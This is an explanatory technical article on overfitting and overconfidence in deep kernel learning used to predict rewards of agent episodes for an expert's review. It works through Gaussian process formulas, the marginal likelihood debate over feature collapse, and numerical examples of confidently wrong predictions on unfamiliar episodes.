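# Overfitting and overconfidence in deep kernel learning for reward prediction

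## Predicting episode rewards with a Gaussian process on learned features

Deep kernel learning (DKL) is a machine-learning method that joins a neural network to a Gaussian process. The network turns each input into a short vector of numbers, called features, and the Gaussian process uses them to predict a value with an error bar. This is meant to combine the pattern-finding of neural networks with the uncertainty estimates of Gaussian processes. But a DKL model can fit its training labels too closely, and it can give wrong predictions with small error bars on inputs unlike any in its training data.

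Overconfidence matters a good deal in reward prediction. An agent, such as a robot or a program that carries out tasks on a computer, produces episodes, each a complete run at a task. An expert scores a few dozen, but thousands more have no score because the expert's time is expensive. A reward predictor is a model that learns from the scored episodes to estimate the rewards of the others. If its error bars are reliable, the expert can score the episodes with wide ones (this is called deferral), and the model's estimates can be used for the rest. But a wrong estimate with a narrow error bar will also be used, without anyone checking it.

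In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) used a similar setup in robotics. They modelled the reward of a robot's trajectory as a Gaussian process over a few features, such as average speed or the smallest distance to another car, and got a mean and a variance for any new trajectory. Their users compared pairs of trajectories because people find it hard to put a number on a single one. But a comparison carries at most one bit of information, and learning from comparisons requires approximation, whereas numerical scores allow exact formulas. The bigger difference is that Bıyık and colleagues chose a few features in advance, whereas DKL has to learn them.

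### Gaussian process regression

Suppose for the moment that somebody has supplied good features, so that each episode is a vector x. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Pick any finite set of inputs, and the function's values there follow a joint Gaussian distribution. To specify one, the modeller needs a mean function, which can be zero if the average score comes off every label first, and a kernel, which sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. The usual choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

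k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The signal variance s² sets how widely rewards vary before any labels are used. The length scale ℓ sets the distance over which rewards stay correlated. The rewards of two episodes ℓ apart have a correlation of 0.61, and the correlation drops quickly at larger distances. The noise variance σ² measures scatter in the scores, as when an expert gives the same episode a 6 on Monday and a 7 on Thursday.

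Write y for the list of centred scores, K for the table of kernel values between all pairs of labeled episodes, c for the list of kernel values between a new episode x and each labeled one, and I for the identity matrix. The prediction for the new episode is then a Gaussian with

mean = cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c

The mean is a weighted sum of the scores. The variance is the prior value s² minus the amount by which the labeled episodes reduce uncertainty about the new episode.

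One label is enough to see how this behaves. Put a labeled episode at feature 0 with a centred reward of 1, and set the signal variance to 1, the length scale to 1 and the noise variance to 0.01. The matrices shrink to single numbers, and K + σ²I is just 1.01. A new episode at distance 0.5 has a covariance of exp(−0.125) = 0.88 with the labeled one. Its mean is 0.88 / 1.01 = 0.87, its variance is 1 − 0.88² / 1.01 = 0.23, and its standard deviation is therefore 0.48. Other distances work the same way:

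| Distance from the labeled episode | Covariance | Predicted mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At distance 3, the label has almost no influence, so the prediction returns to the average reward with the full prior standard deviation, as it should for an episode unlike anything the expert has scored. But the formulas use nothing about the new episode except its distance from the labeled one in feature space. An episode that lands on feature 0 gets a standard deviation of 0.10 however little it resembles the labeled one in other respects. The length scale matters just as much. Increasing it from 1 to 3 lowers the standard deviation at distance 0.5 from 0.48 to 0.19, even though the expert has scored nothing new.

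The variance formula doesn't include the scores. If the expert had given −1 instead of 1, every standard deviation in the table would be the same. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the *Regression* chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes, note that this is a general property of the Gaussian distribution. *Gaussian Process Inference*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, adds that the scores do affect the error bars indirectly, because the user fits the kernel's settings to the scores. This indirect effect is important for DKL. If two nearly identical episodes have clashing scores, the error bars around them widen only if fitting raises the noise or shortens the length scale.

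The variance in the formula above is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data, and more labels nearby would shrink it. The noise variance σ² is irreducible because extra episodes won't make the expert more consistent. The variance should include σ² when it is used to compute an interval for the score the expert would write down, but not when it is used to decide where another label would help.

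### The deep kernel

An episode may be an hour of video or a log of thousands of actions, and the raw distance between two such recordings is a poor guide to whether an expert would score them alike. Images have the same problem. In *Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015) trained models to predict the angle of a rotated face, and found that a standard kernel on the pixels gave very little correlation between faces at similar angles.

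Their remedy is to put a neural network g with weights w, the feature extractor, in front of the kernel:

k(g(x), g(x′))

Every formula above still holds when g(x) replaces x, and the result is a proper GP over the original inputs. On the face images, the trained kernel gave high correlations to faces at similar angles, regardless of whose faces they were.

What remains is to choose w. The standard tool for setting a GP's length scale, signal variance and noise is the marginal likelihood, the probability the model gives to the observed labels after averaging over all the functions the GP allows. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2026), in *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes*, still describe maximising it as the predominant approach. For n labels its logarithm is

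log p(y) = −½ yᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (n/2) log 2π

The first term measures data fit and is the only one that contains the labels. It is very negative when the kernel makes the pattern of labels improbable, such as when neighbouring episodes have opposite scores. The second term is the complexity penalty. Its determinant measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible label sets. A kernel that lets rewards vary sharply from one episode to the next covers many label sets and gives each little probability, so the penalty is larger whatever the labels are. The last term is a constant.

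With few settings to choose, the balance between the two terms works well. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a GP with length scale 1 and noise 0.1 (as a standard deviation), then refitted it with wrong length scales. With a length scale of 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005 and the curve bent sharply to fit two neighbouring points that differed only by noise. With a length scale of 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89 and the curve smoothed over most of the structure. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true settings than in either case. Dive into Deep Learning fits 50 noisy points from a sum of two sine waves and estimates a noise level of 0.24, when the true value is 0.25. The standard teaching is based on results like these. A lecture slide in Rasmussen (2022), *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, states it as "Occam's razor is automatic and avoids overfitting".

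DKL trains the network the same way. The marginal likelihood depends on K, K depends on the features, and the features depend on w, so the chain rule gives a gradient for every weight, and training adjusts the weights and the kernel's own settings together. This makes the weights hyperparameters of the GP, meaning parameters of its kernel. The marginal likelihood averages over functions for a given kernel, but not over kernels. Training picks the one set of weights with the highest marginal likelihood, with no prior or posterior over the weights, and the predictive variance is computed as if those weights were known for certain. Two quite different feature extractors might fit thirty scored episodes equally well but lead to different predictions for the thirty-first, and the error bar will not reflect that difference.

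A plain squared-exponential GP has three parameters to fit. For their smaller datasets, Wilson and colleagues used a network with layers of 1000, 500, 50 and 2 units. With 19 input variables, as in one dataset of 3,338 examples, this network has about 546,000 weights and biases.

### Where the method came from

The earliest version, Salakhutdinov and Hinton's *Using Deep Belief Nets to Learn Covariance Kernels for Gaussian Processes* (2007), addressed almost exactly the problem of the busy expert, with many inputs but very few labels. They first trained a network on the inputs alone, so that its top layer could roughly reconstruct them, then placed a GP on that layer, and finally fine-tuned the weights by maximizing the marginal likelihood. The test was again to predict the angle of a face. They trained on 12,000 images of 30 people, with at most 1,000 labeled, and tested on 10 other people.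 With 100 labels, a plain GP on the pixels had a root mean squared error of 22.2 degrees, and the fine-tuned model had 15.3. Even with 1,000 labels, the plain GP's error was 16.3 degrees.

Salakhutdinov and Hinton argued that the network, with 2.8 million parameters, need not overfit 100 labels, because each image supplies hundreds of pixel values to learn from and the labels only refine features the network has already learned.

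Calandra, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Manifold Gaussian Processes for Regression*, removed the first stage and trained the network and GP together on the marginal likelihood from the start, so the features also had to be learned from the labels. They wanted to model functions with jumps, like the forces on a walking robot's leg when the foot lands, which ordinary kernels smooth over. On a simple step function with 100 training points, their model had a test error of 0.02, against 0.58 for a GP with a squared-exponential kernel. On data from a real two-legged robot the gain was slight, 0.19 against 0.20. A variant with a linear map in place of the nonlinear network overfitted the robot data, with an error of 0.03 on the training points and 0.66 on the test points. Its marginal likelihood was also the worst of the six models compared, so the cause was probably a failed optimisation rather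 than the objective itself. Calandra and colleagues warn that joint training has many local optima, and *Active Learning for Manifold Gaussian Process Regression* (2025), which builds on their model, repeats the warning, particularly for networks with many weights.

Calandra and colleagues also reported overfitting. When there were few training points around the step, the model sometimes put it in slightly the wrong place. They attributed this to the network being deterministic, so that it gives a single location for the step even when the data are consistent with several. They wrote that ideally one would average over the possibilities, but that average has no closed form. They expected the problem whenever a model has more parameters than data points, as nearly every DKL model since has had.

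Wilson and colleagues named deep kernel learning (DKL) and made it fast enough for large datasets. DKL matched or beat a stand-alone network of the same architecture on all sixteen regression problems they tested. They also claimed that the marginal likelihood automatically calibrates the model's complexity "without the need for regularization or cross-validation". Much of the later argument is about this claim, which Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) contested in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*.

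Some details of the 2015 experiments limit how far that claim applies. Wilson and colleagues trained the network first on squared error and then on the marginal likelihood, so the features didn't come from the marginal likelihood alone. The smallest of the sixteen datasets had 2,565 examples, far more than a few dozen scored episodes. Nearly all the evidence concerned the accuracy of the mean. The only evidence about the error bars was one plot, of a function with several steps, where the uncertainty looked reasonable.

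### Inducing points and the variational bound

Exact GP training on n episodes takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n², which is manageable for a few dozen episodes but difficult for tens of thousands. The exact formulas also require Gaussian noise, which rules out pass-or-fail labels. The usual solution to both problems is to summarise the data with M inducing points, where M is far smaller than n. These are made-up inputs whose function values u stand in for the whole dataset. In DKL they sit in feature space, at the output of the network. The user gives u a Gaussian distribution q(u) and fits its mean and covariance together with the model's other parameters.

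The fitting needs a new objective, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

ELBO = E[log p(y | f)] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))

The first term is the expected log probability of the labels when the function f follows the approximation. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q(u) is from the GP's prior p(u). The ELBO is a lower bound on log p(y) because log p(y) equals the ELBO plus the divergence between the approximate and true posteriors, which is never negative. Raising the ELBO by adjusting q therefore improves the approximation. Raising it by adjusting the kernel or the network weights is a substitute for raising the marginal likelihood, and how well this works depends on how tight the bound is. With too few inducing points, the approximation changes the fitted kernel as well as the speed. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (Ober, 2022) gives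 a one-dimensional example in which the exact marginal likelihood selects a length scale of 0.415, while ten inducing points lead to 0.526 and two lead to 1.100.

The ELBO also allows training on minibatches, which are random subsets of the labeled examples. Its first term is a sum over those examples, so a minibatch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The exact marginal likelihood can't be written as such a sum, because the determinant depends on all the examples jointly. *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (2016), a follow-up to the DKL paper, used the ELBO to train deep kernels on minibatches and to extend them to classification.

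### Measuring accuracy and uncertainty

Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical gap between the predicted mean and the true score on test episodes. It does not depend on the error bars.

Test log likelihood takes them into account. It is the average log probability the model gives to test scores it hasn't seen. For one prediction with mean m and total variance v (epistemic plus noise), the negative log probability of the true score y is

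½ log(2πv) + (y − m)² / 2v

If a prediction is off by 1, the loss is 1.4 with a standard deviation of 1 and 48.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the RMSE is the same in both cases. Justified confidence lowers the loss. A prediction that is exactly right has a loss of 0.9 with the wider standard deviation and −1.4 with the narrower one. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, a few confident mistakes can dominate the average, so a model can have a very poor test log likelihood even when its RMSE looks fine.

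Expected calibration error is mostly used for classifiers. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of predictions that were correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If a model is 90% confident on a hundred episodes and right on seventy of them, that bin has a gap of 0.2. For numerical scores, the analogous check is whether 95% intervals contain the true score about 95% of the time. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a predictor is useful. A predictor that gives every episode the average reward, with an error bar that matches the overall spread, can pass this check without helping the expert choose which episodes to look at.

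AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of another, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Salakhutdinov and Hinton used it to measure how well a classifier separated odd digits from even ones. In work on uncertainty, the score is usually the predicted variance, and the groups are inputs similar to the training data and inputs unlike it, called out-of-distribution inputs. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so multiplying every error bar by ten leaves it unchanged, and it can't reveal uniform overconfidence. But if an expert has time to check fifty more episodes, only the ranking matters for choosing them.

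## Why the marginal likelihood rewards correlated features

The 2015 DKL paper's claim that the marginal likelihood calibrates the model's complexity relies on a balance between the data-fit term and the complexity penalty. Ober and colleagues argued in 2021 that training upsets this balance. Once training has adjusted the signal variance, the data-fit term is the same for every choice of features. Only the complexity penalty can then favour one feature extractor over another, and it is smallest when all the labeled episodes are strongly correlated. In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025), Wilson, Hu and colleagues, who introduced DKL, accept the algebra but reject the conclusion.

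### The data-fit term at the optimum

Divide every entry of the kernel matrix K by the signal variance s². The result is a table of correlations, R, which depends only on the features and the length scale. Write r for the noise-to-signal ratio σ²/s², and M for R + rI. Then K + σ²I equals s²M, and the log marginal likelihood of n scores becomes

log p(y) = −(n/2) log s² − ½ log det M − yᵀM⁻¹y / (2s²) − (n/2) log 2π

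The complexity penalty has split into two parts, one for the signal variance and one for the correlations. The third term is the data fit. Now hold M fixed and look for the best s². Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives

−n / (2s²) + yᵀM⁻¹y / (2s⁴) = 0, so s² = yᵀM⁻¹y / n

With this value of s², the data-fit term is −n/2, which is Proposition 1 of Ober and colleagues. It holds for any kernel multiplied by an adjustable signal variance, provided the noise is adjustable too. Nearly all GP models in use meet both conditions. Ober and colleagues credit most of the proof to earlier work by Moore and colleagues, who had used the formula for s² to remove one parameter from the optimisation.

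If the scores came from the model, yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y would equal n on average. Adjusting s² makes it exactly n, so the overall size of the scores matches what the model predicts. Any set of features can achieve this, so the data-fit term ends at −n/2. With thirty scored episodes that is −15, whether the features capture what the expert looks for or scatter the episodes at random. When Ober and colleagues trained a DKL model five times on a toy problem with 200 points, the data-fit term settled near −100 in each run, and nearly all the difference in final marginal likelihood came from the complexity penalty.

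### From a constant data fit to correlated features

Two episodes with correlation ρ and no noise have a correlation matrix with determinant 1 − ρ². Its logarithm is 0 when the episodes are uncorrelated, −1.66 at a correlation of 0.9 and −3.92 at 0.99, and it falls without limit as the correlation approaches one. With more episodes, the log determinant and the penalty similarly fall as some of the episodes approach perfect correlation with each other.

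Ober and colleagues reasoned that training can reduce the penalty by lowering either s² or log det M. They saw little room to lower s² without harming the data fit, so they concluded that most of the reduction comes from log det M. An ordinary kernel has few ways to lower log det M, because one length scale applies to every pair of episodes. A deep kernel can move each episode separately. They wrote that with enough weights it can "hack" the kernel matrix, raising correlations with little effect on the data fit.

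Their toy runs fit this account. The trained DKL model had correlations close to one between all the inputs they plotted, whereas correlations under a plain squared-exponential kernel fell with distance, as usual. Runs that ended with weaker correlations also ended with a lower marginal likelihood. But these results come from a single one-dimensional dataset, and they don't show which part of the objective produced the correlations.

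van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, went a step further. They connected the log determinant to feature collapse, in which a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. Their proposition is that the marginal likelihood of a DKL model can become arbitrarily large if the feature extractor may map data points arbitrarily close together.

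Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an informal proof that starts from Proposition 1. They assume the signal variance is already at its optimum, so the data-fit term is −n/2 and only the log determinant remains. If two episodes have identical features, two rows of R are identical and its determinant is zero. Noise keeps the determinant of M above zero, but the noise is also adjustable. As the two episodes' features converge and the noise approaches zero, the log determinant goes to minus infinity and the likelihood grows without bound. They add that a real network's limited capacity keeps the likelihood finite in practice. They also extend the argument to inducing points, because the ELBO approximates the exact marginal likelihood closely with enough of them.

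### The missing dependence on the labels

Wilson and colleagues object to treating s² as fixed while the features move. The best s² is yᵀM⁻¹y / n, which contains both the scores and the correlations. If the features change, it changes too. Substituting it into the log marginal likelihood and dropping constants leaves

−(n/2) log(yᵀM⁻¹y / n) − ½ log det M

The scores still affect the marginal likelihood, but now through the signal-variance part of the complexity penalty instead of the data-fit term. If the network gives nearly identical features to episodes with very different scores, yᵀM⁻¹y becomes very large, because the model needs a very large signal variance to explain the differences. log|M| then falls while the signal-variance part rises, and the algebra alone doesn't determine which change is bigger. Wilson and colleagues therefore call the 2021 argument a technical oversight and say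 it is "not clear" that a flexible kernel will correlate the data too strongly.

They support this with a point about ordinary kernels. A plain squared-exponential GP can also shrink the log determinant by making its length scale very large. If only the log determinant mattered, every GP would learn a huge length scale and predict almost straight lines. This doesn't happen, even on noise-free data where the curve has to pass through every point, because the term containing the scores limits the length scale.

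The objection is correct but incomplete. Ober and colleagues did say that training raises correlations while limiting the harm to the data fit, which allows the labels some influence, but their formula treated the signal variance as nearly fixed. Van Amersfoort and colleagues' proof has the same gap. However, the response includes no experiment or worked example showing how the two terms trade off when a network can place the episodes anywhere.

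### Four episodes worked by hand

A small example, which comes from none of the papers but uses only the formula above, settles much of this. Four episodes have centred rewards 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the noise-to-signal ratio r is fixed at 0.01. The network can either keep episodes far apart, with correlation 0, or merge them, with correlation 1. We compare the arrangements by setting s² to its best value for each and adding the two terms, which for four scores are −2 log s² and −½ log det M. The sum is in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so a gain of one nat makes the labels about 2.7 times as probable.

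| Arrangement of the features | Best s² | Signal-variance term | Log-determinant term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four apart | 0.99 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Equal rewards merged into two points | 0.50 | 1.40 | 3.91 | 5.30 |
| Unequal rewards merged into two points | 100 | −9.21 | 3.91 | −5.30 |
| All four merged | 100 | −9.21 | 6.21 | −3.00 |

(The second row is off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

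The log-determinant term alone is highest when all four episodes merge, but the full objective is 3.00 nats lower there than with unrelated features, so the labels are only about a twentieth as probable. This is evidence against the 2021 argument, which suggests that the log determinant decides the outcome and so implies that training would collapse all the episodes into one point. The two middle rows are stronger evidence. They have the same log determinant, but one gains 5.30 nats and the other loses 5.30. They differ only in whether the merged episodes have equal scores.

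For any n centred scores, not just these rewards, merging every episode lowers the log marginal likelihood by ½ log(1 + n/r) nats relative to unrelated features, and this penalty grows as the noise ratio r shrinks. Van Amersfoort and colleagues' proposition that the marginal likelihood can become arbitrarily large remains true, because merging the equal-reward pairs adds log(1 + 2/r) nats, which grows without limit as r approaches zero. But the proposition needs a qualification, because moving episodes together while the noise vanishes can also lower the log marginal likelihood without bound. The scores determine which happens.

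The gain also depends on the distance between the two merged points. It is 5.30 nats when their correlation is 0, 4.07 when it is 0.5, and 1.60 when it is 0.9. The marginal likelihood therefore rewards pulling episodes with equal scores together and pushing the resulting groups apart.

Ranković and Schwaller (2025), in *GOLLuM*, describe the same effect as an advantage. They fine-tuned language models on the marginal likelihood of a GP to find high-yield chemical reactions from text descriptions. They rewrote the data-fit term as a weighted sum over pairs of reactions, and argued that training therefore moves reactions with similar yields closer together and others further apart. This argument is only a sketch, because the weights change with the features, but the direction of the effect matches the four-episode case. In their main test, the method found 43% of the top 5% of reactions within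 50 rounds of search, compared with 24% using fixed language-model features.

A reward predictor has to group episodes by label to some extent. An expert who scores a cleaning robot may not care about the colour of the carpet, and a good feature extractor should then ignore it. But the marginal likelihood rewards ignoring *every* difference between equally scored episodes. Suppose two episodes both scored 1, one because the robot cleaned the room slowly and well, the other because it worked fast but missed a corner. Mapping them to the same features raises the marginal likelihood, even though their differences may matter for predicting the next episode's score.

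The rewards don't have to be exactly equal. If the four rewards are instead 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1, merging the first two and the last two still gains 3.12 nats, because the model can treat the small remaining differences as noise.

### Ordinary length scales and movable inputs

Total collapse does not maximize the marginal likelihood, yet Ober and colleagues observed correlations near one across their whole toy problem. These findings are compatible because highly correlated function values can still differ. The difference between two function values has variance 2s²(1 − ρ), where s² is the variance of each value and ρ is their correlation. If s² is 100 and ρ is 0.99, the difference has variance 2, which is large enough for the two values to differ considerably.

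Another example has four episodes without noise, with rewards in equal steps (3, 1, −1 and −3, divided by √5 so that their variance is 1). The network has learned a single feature that copies the reward. With a length scale of three steps, neighbouring episodes have a correlation of 0.95, and the marginal likelihood is 2.45 nats higher than with unrelated features. With a length scale of ten steps, even the two most distant episodes have a correlation of 0.96, the best s² rises to about 50, and the gain is 4.76 nats. Each further tenfold increase in the length scale adds roughly 4.6 nats, and only noise would limit the gain.

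If we swap the features of the two middle episodes, the rewards along the line become 3, −1, 1, −3. The log determinant doesn't change, but at a length scale of three steps, the gain of 2.45 nats becomes a loss of 8.21, because a slowly varying function can't easily go down, up and down again.

The argument from ordinary length scales falls short for deep kernels because the network can move the GP's inputs. Wilson and colleagues are right that a plain GP doesn't learn an enormous length scale on data with bends in it. Its inputs are fixed, so a long length scale makes the bends very improbable. But if a deep kernel's network places the episodes along a line in order of their scores, the GP only has to fit a straight line, and a very long length scale barely lowers the marginal likelihood. Near-perfect correlation between all the labeled episodes can then give a high marginal likelihood even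 though their scores differ.

The calculation shows which arrangement the objective favours, but whether a real network reaches it depends on the architecture, starting weights and training time. Ober and colleagues found that training on the toy problem was unstable and that different starts gave different final values.

### The noise floor

In the four-episode case, the gain from merging the equal-reward pairs is log(1 + 2/r), so the noise ratio controls its size:

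| Noise-to-signal ratio r | Gain from merging equal rewards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 nats |
| 0.1 | 3.04 nats |
| 0.01 | 5.30 nats |
| 0.001 | 7.60 nats |

Below about 0.1, each tenfold cut in the ratio adds roughly 2.3 nats to the gain. The gain also grows quickly with the number of episodes. With fifteen episodes scored 1 and fifteen scored −1, merging each group gains 102 nats at a ratio of 0.01 and 39 nats at a ratio of 1.

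Van Amersfoort and colleagues' argument that the likelihood can grow without bound requires the noise to approach zero, and they note that noise usually can't be set to zero. But if the noise is fitted during training, its estimate may fall far below the true scatter in the scores. Merged episodes with identical scores look like perfectly repeatable measurements, and merging them raises the likelihood more when the noise is lower.

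A modeller can stop this by setting a floor under the noise variance. If σ² can't go below some value σ₀², every eigenvalue of K + σ²I is at least σ₀², and the data-fit term can never be positive. Whatever the network does,

log p(y) ≤ −(n/2) log(2πσ₀²)

A natural way to choose the floor for reward prediction is to have the expert score some episodes twice without seeing the earlier scores. If the noise in the two scores is independent and has the same variance σ², their difference has variance 2σ², so half the variance of the differences estimates σ². An expert whose repeated scores typically differ by a point has a noise standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a model that fits the labels to within 0.05 points is fitting them more closely than their noise justifies.

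But a floor caps the gain without reversing it. Even at a ratio of 1, where half the variance in the scores is noise, merging equal rewards is better than keeping them apart. (With the noise held at its floor, Proposition 1 also stops being exact, because its proof lets signal and noise grow or shrink together.)

### What the response refutes and what remains

The response shows that the labels matter a great deal even though the data-fit term is constant. The two ways of pairing four episodes illustrate this, and the labels also rule out merging everything. The response also weakens the case for using Proposition 1 as evidence of overfitting, because the proposition applies equally to a plain GP with three parameters, where the marginal likelihood usually works well.

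The network's freedom is still a problem. Suppose the expert had scored the same four episodes 1, −1, 1 and −1. A network flexible enough to merge the first with the third and the second with the fourth would gain 5.30 nats again. The marginal likelihood depends on the recordings only through their features, so it is equally high whether the merged episodes share something the expert cares about or have nothing in common but a score. A plain GP can't pair episodes by score in this way. The complexity penalty grows with the range of label sets that *one* kernel covers, but not with the number of kernels training could have picked from. With a few dozen scores and half a million weights, there may be a kernel to suit almost any set of labels.

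Wilson and colleagues accept that DKL can overfit. They write that the marginal likelihood can be misaligned with generalisation, and they name failure to represent uncertainty as one cause, which fits DKL because it settles on a single set of weights. They also note that a model can underfit when a setting makes the training data improbable but would predict well after the model had seen some of them, and they recommend a conditional version of the marginal likelihood for this. They also suggest training the network first and then freezing it, averaging over its weights, or using weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They maintain that DKL often performs well with careful training, even on small datasets, and point out that variational autoencoders, a kind of generative model, train millions of weights on a bound on the marginal likelihood. That comparison is not very reassuring for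 reward prediction, because an autoencoder typically learns from many thousands of images with hundreds of pixels each, while a reward predictor may have thirty numbers.

Weight decay is a doubtful remedy. Ober pointed out in 2022 that if a penalty on the weights shrinks all the features, the GP can shrink its length scale by the same factor. The kernel depends only on distance divided by length scale, so every correlation stays the same. This removes the most obvious way weight decay might prevent strong correlations, though it may still help in some networks.

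*Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes a way to restrict that adjustment. The method trains a deep kernel across many tasks, with a narrow prior that limits how much the length scales can adapt to each task. Its objective also omits the noise when computing the probability of the data, so the model can't treat differences between merged points as noise. The paper attributes the absence of feature collapse partly to these choices, since training on many tasks alone had not reliably prevented it.

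Ober and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the response, and the 2021 account is still in use. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) cites the two 2021 papers for the claim that unconstrained networks fail to preserve distances and make overconfident predictions. That claim holds if the objective favours discarding differences between equally scored episodes and the network is flexible enough to do so, even if the log determinant doesn't outweigh the rest of the objective.

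## How unfamiliar episodes receive confident predictions

Near the episodes an expert has scored, a deep kernel model can fit the scores so closely that its predictions swing sharply between similar episodes. It can also assign an episode unlike any of the scored ones almost the same features as one of them, which gives the prediction a narrow error bar.

The toy problem of Ober and colleagues shows the bad fit near the labels. Their DKL model fitted a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly beyond the data, while a plain GP fitted a smooth one through the same points. The same network without a GP, trained on squared error for the same number of steps, also overfitted, but less. Testing on held-out points would probably reveal this overfitting. Confident errors on unfamiliar episodes are harder to notice, because testing on familiar held-out episodes doesn't reveal them.

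### How the difference gets lost

Suppose an expert has given a cleaning robot a 1 for each episode in which the room ended up clean and a −1 for each in which it didn't. The robot broke nothing in any of these episodes. In a new episode, it knocks over a vase, sweeps up the pieces and leaves a spotless floor. The expert would give this episode a −1 because the robot broke the vase.

To predict the labeled scores, the features only have to separate clean floors from dirty ones. No label depends on breakages, so the training objective doesn't reward keeping information about them in the features. As the four-episode example showed, it favours discarding differences between equally scored episodes. If the trained network responds only to the state of the floor, it gives the new vase episode the features of a well-cleaned room. The GP receives only those features, so it computes a distance of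 zero to two labeled episodes and therefore a small variance. The variance is correct for that distance, but the distance doesn't reflect the breakage.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) splits the requirement into two conditions. The output layer's uncertainty must increase as features move away from the training data, and the network must keep inputs apart when they differ in ways that matter, such as the meaning of a sentence. A GP with a squared-exponential kernel meets the first condition, but ordinary DKL training does not guarantee the second.

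Van Amersfoort and colleagues write that the DKL objective pushes far-away inputs onto the features of training points. Their argument strictly covers only the labeled inputs, because the marginal likelihood contains no others. Unfamiliar inputs are mapped onto those features as a side effect, and some may instead land far from all of them. The dispute over the objective therefore matters less here. Wilson and colleagues question whether training would correlate the labeled episodes too strongly, but a network that discards information about the vase for any reason will produce the same narrow error bar. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes how ordinary classifiers can also discard much of their input when a shortcut predicts the training labels well.

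A network is sometimes right to discard a difference between inputs, such as the colour of the carpet. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the term feature collapse, gives an example with two inputs, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of the first input, with occasional errors, so the best classifier ignores the second. Suppose a new case has the values 1 and 1000. If the second input is a medical measurement, the model should flag the case as unfamiliar. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the model should ignore it. The training data fit both interpretations equally well. Similarly, the model can't learn from thirty scores, all from rooms with grey carpets and no breakages, that a broken vase matters and a red carpet doesn't. It needs other information,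 such as a further label or an assumption built into the network.

### A fifth episode

The four-episode example puts numbers on this. The episodes had rewards 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the network merged each equal pair into one point, with no correlation between the two points. The noise-to-signal ratio was 0.01 and the best signal variance was 0.4975. Suppose the vase episode lands exactly on the reward-1 point. Two labels already sit there, so the GP formulas reduce to

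mean = 2 / 2.01 = 0.995

variance = 0.4975 × 0.01 / 2.01 = 0.0025

The standard deviation of the predicted reward is 0.05. If the true reward is −1, the error is about 40 standard deviations. (Adding the scoring noise, to predict what the expert would write down, widens the standard deviation to 0.09 and still leaves an error of 23.)

The features don't have to coincide exactly. The next table moves the new episode gradually away from the reward-1 point while keeping it uncorrelated with the other one:

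| Correlation with the reward-1 point | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Error if the true reward is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.05 | 40 standard deviations |
| 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.11 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 0.896 | 0.31 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.61 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.4 |

A correlation of 0.9 means a distance of almost half a length scale, and the prediction is still badly overconfident. Only in the last row, where the features are far from both points, does the GP return to the average reward with its full prior standard deviation of 0.71. (That value depends on holding the noise *ratio* fixed. With the noise variance itself fixed at 0.005, it would be 1.00, while the standard deviation on the merged point would stay at 0.05.)

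More labels of the usual kind make the problem worse. If the reward-1 point has fifteen episodes instead of two and the noise variance stays at 0.005, the standard deviation there falls to about 0.02. The extra labels add no information about vases, but the prediction for the vase episode becomes more than twice as confident.

A single label on the vase episode would help a great deal, because the reward-1 point would then combine unequal rewards, which the marginal likelihood penalises heavily. But under deferral the expert sees only episodes with wide error bars, and the vase episode has a narrow error bar, so the expert would not see it.

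### Two-dimensional tests

When a network has only two inputs, we can plot where it maps every point. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a classifier on two round clusters of points, one per class, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. They marked one of these, well away from both clusters, with a star. The unconstrained network squashed the whole plane onto a single line and mapped the star onto one of the classes. A network with two constraints, meant to stop it from merging or stretching inputs too much, kept the star away from the data.

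Two clusters differ along one direction, so a classifier needs only a point's position along that direction. Once the network discards the other coordinate, a point can be arbitrarily far from both clusters in that coordinate and still have the features of a class member.

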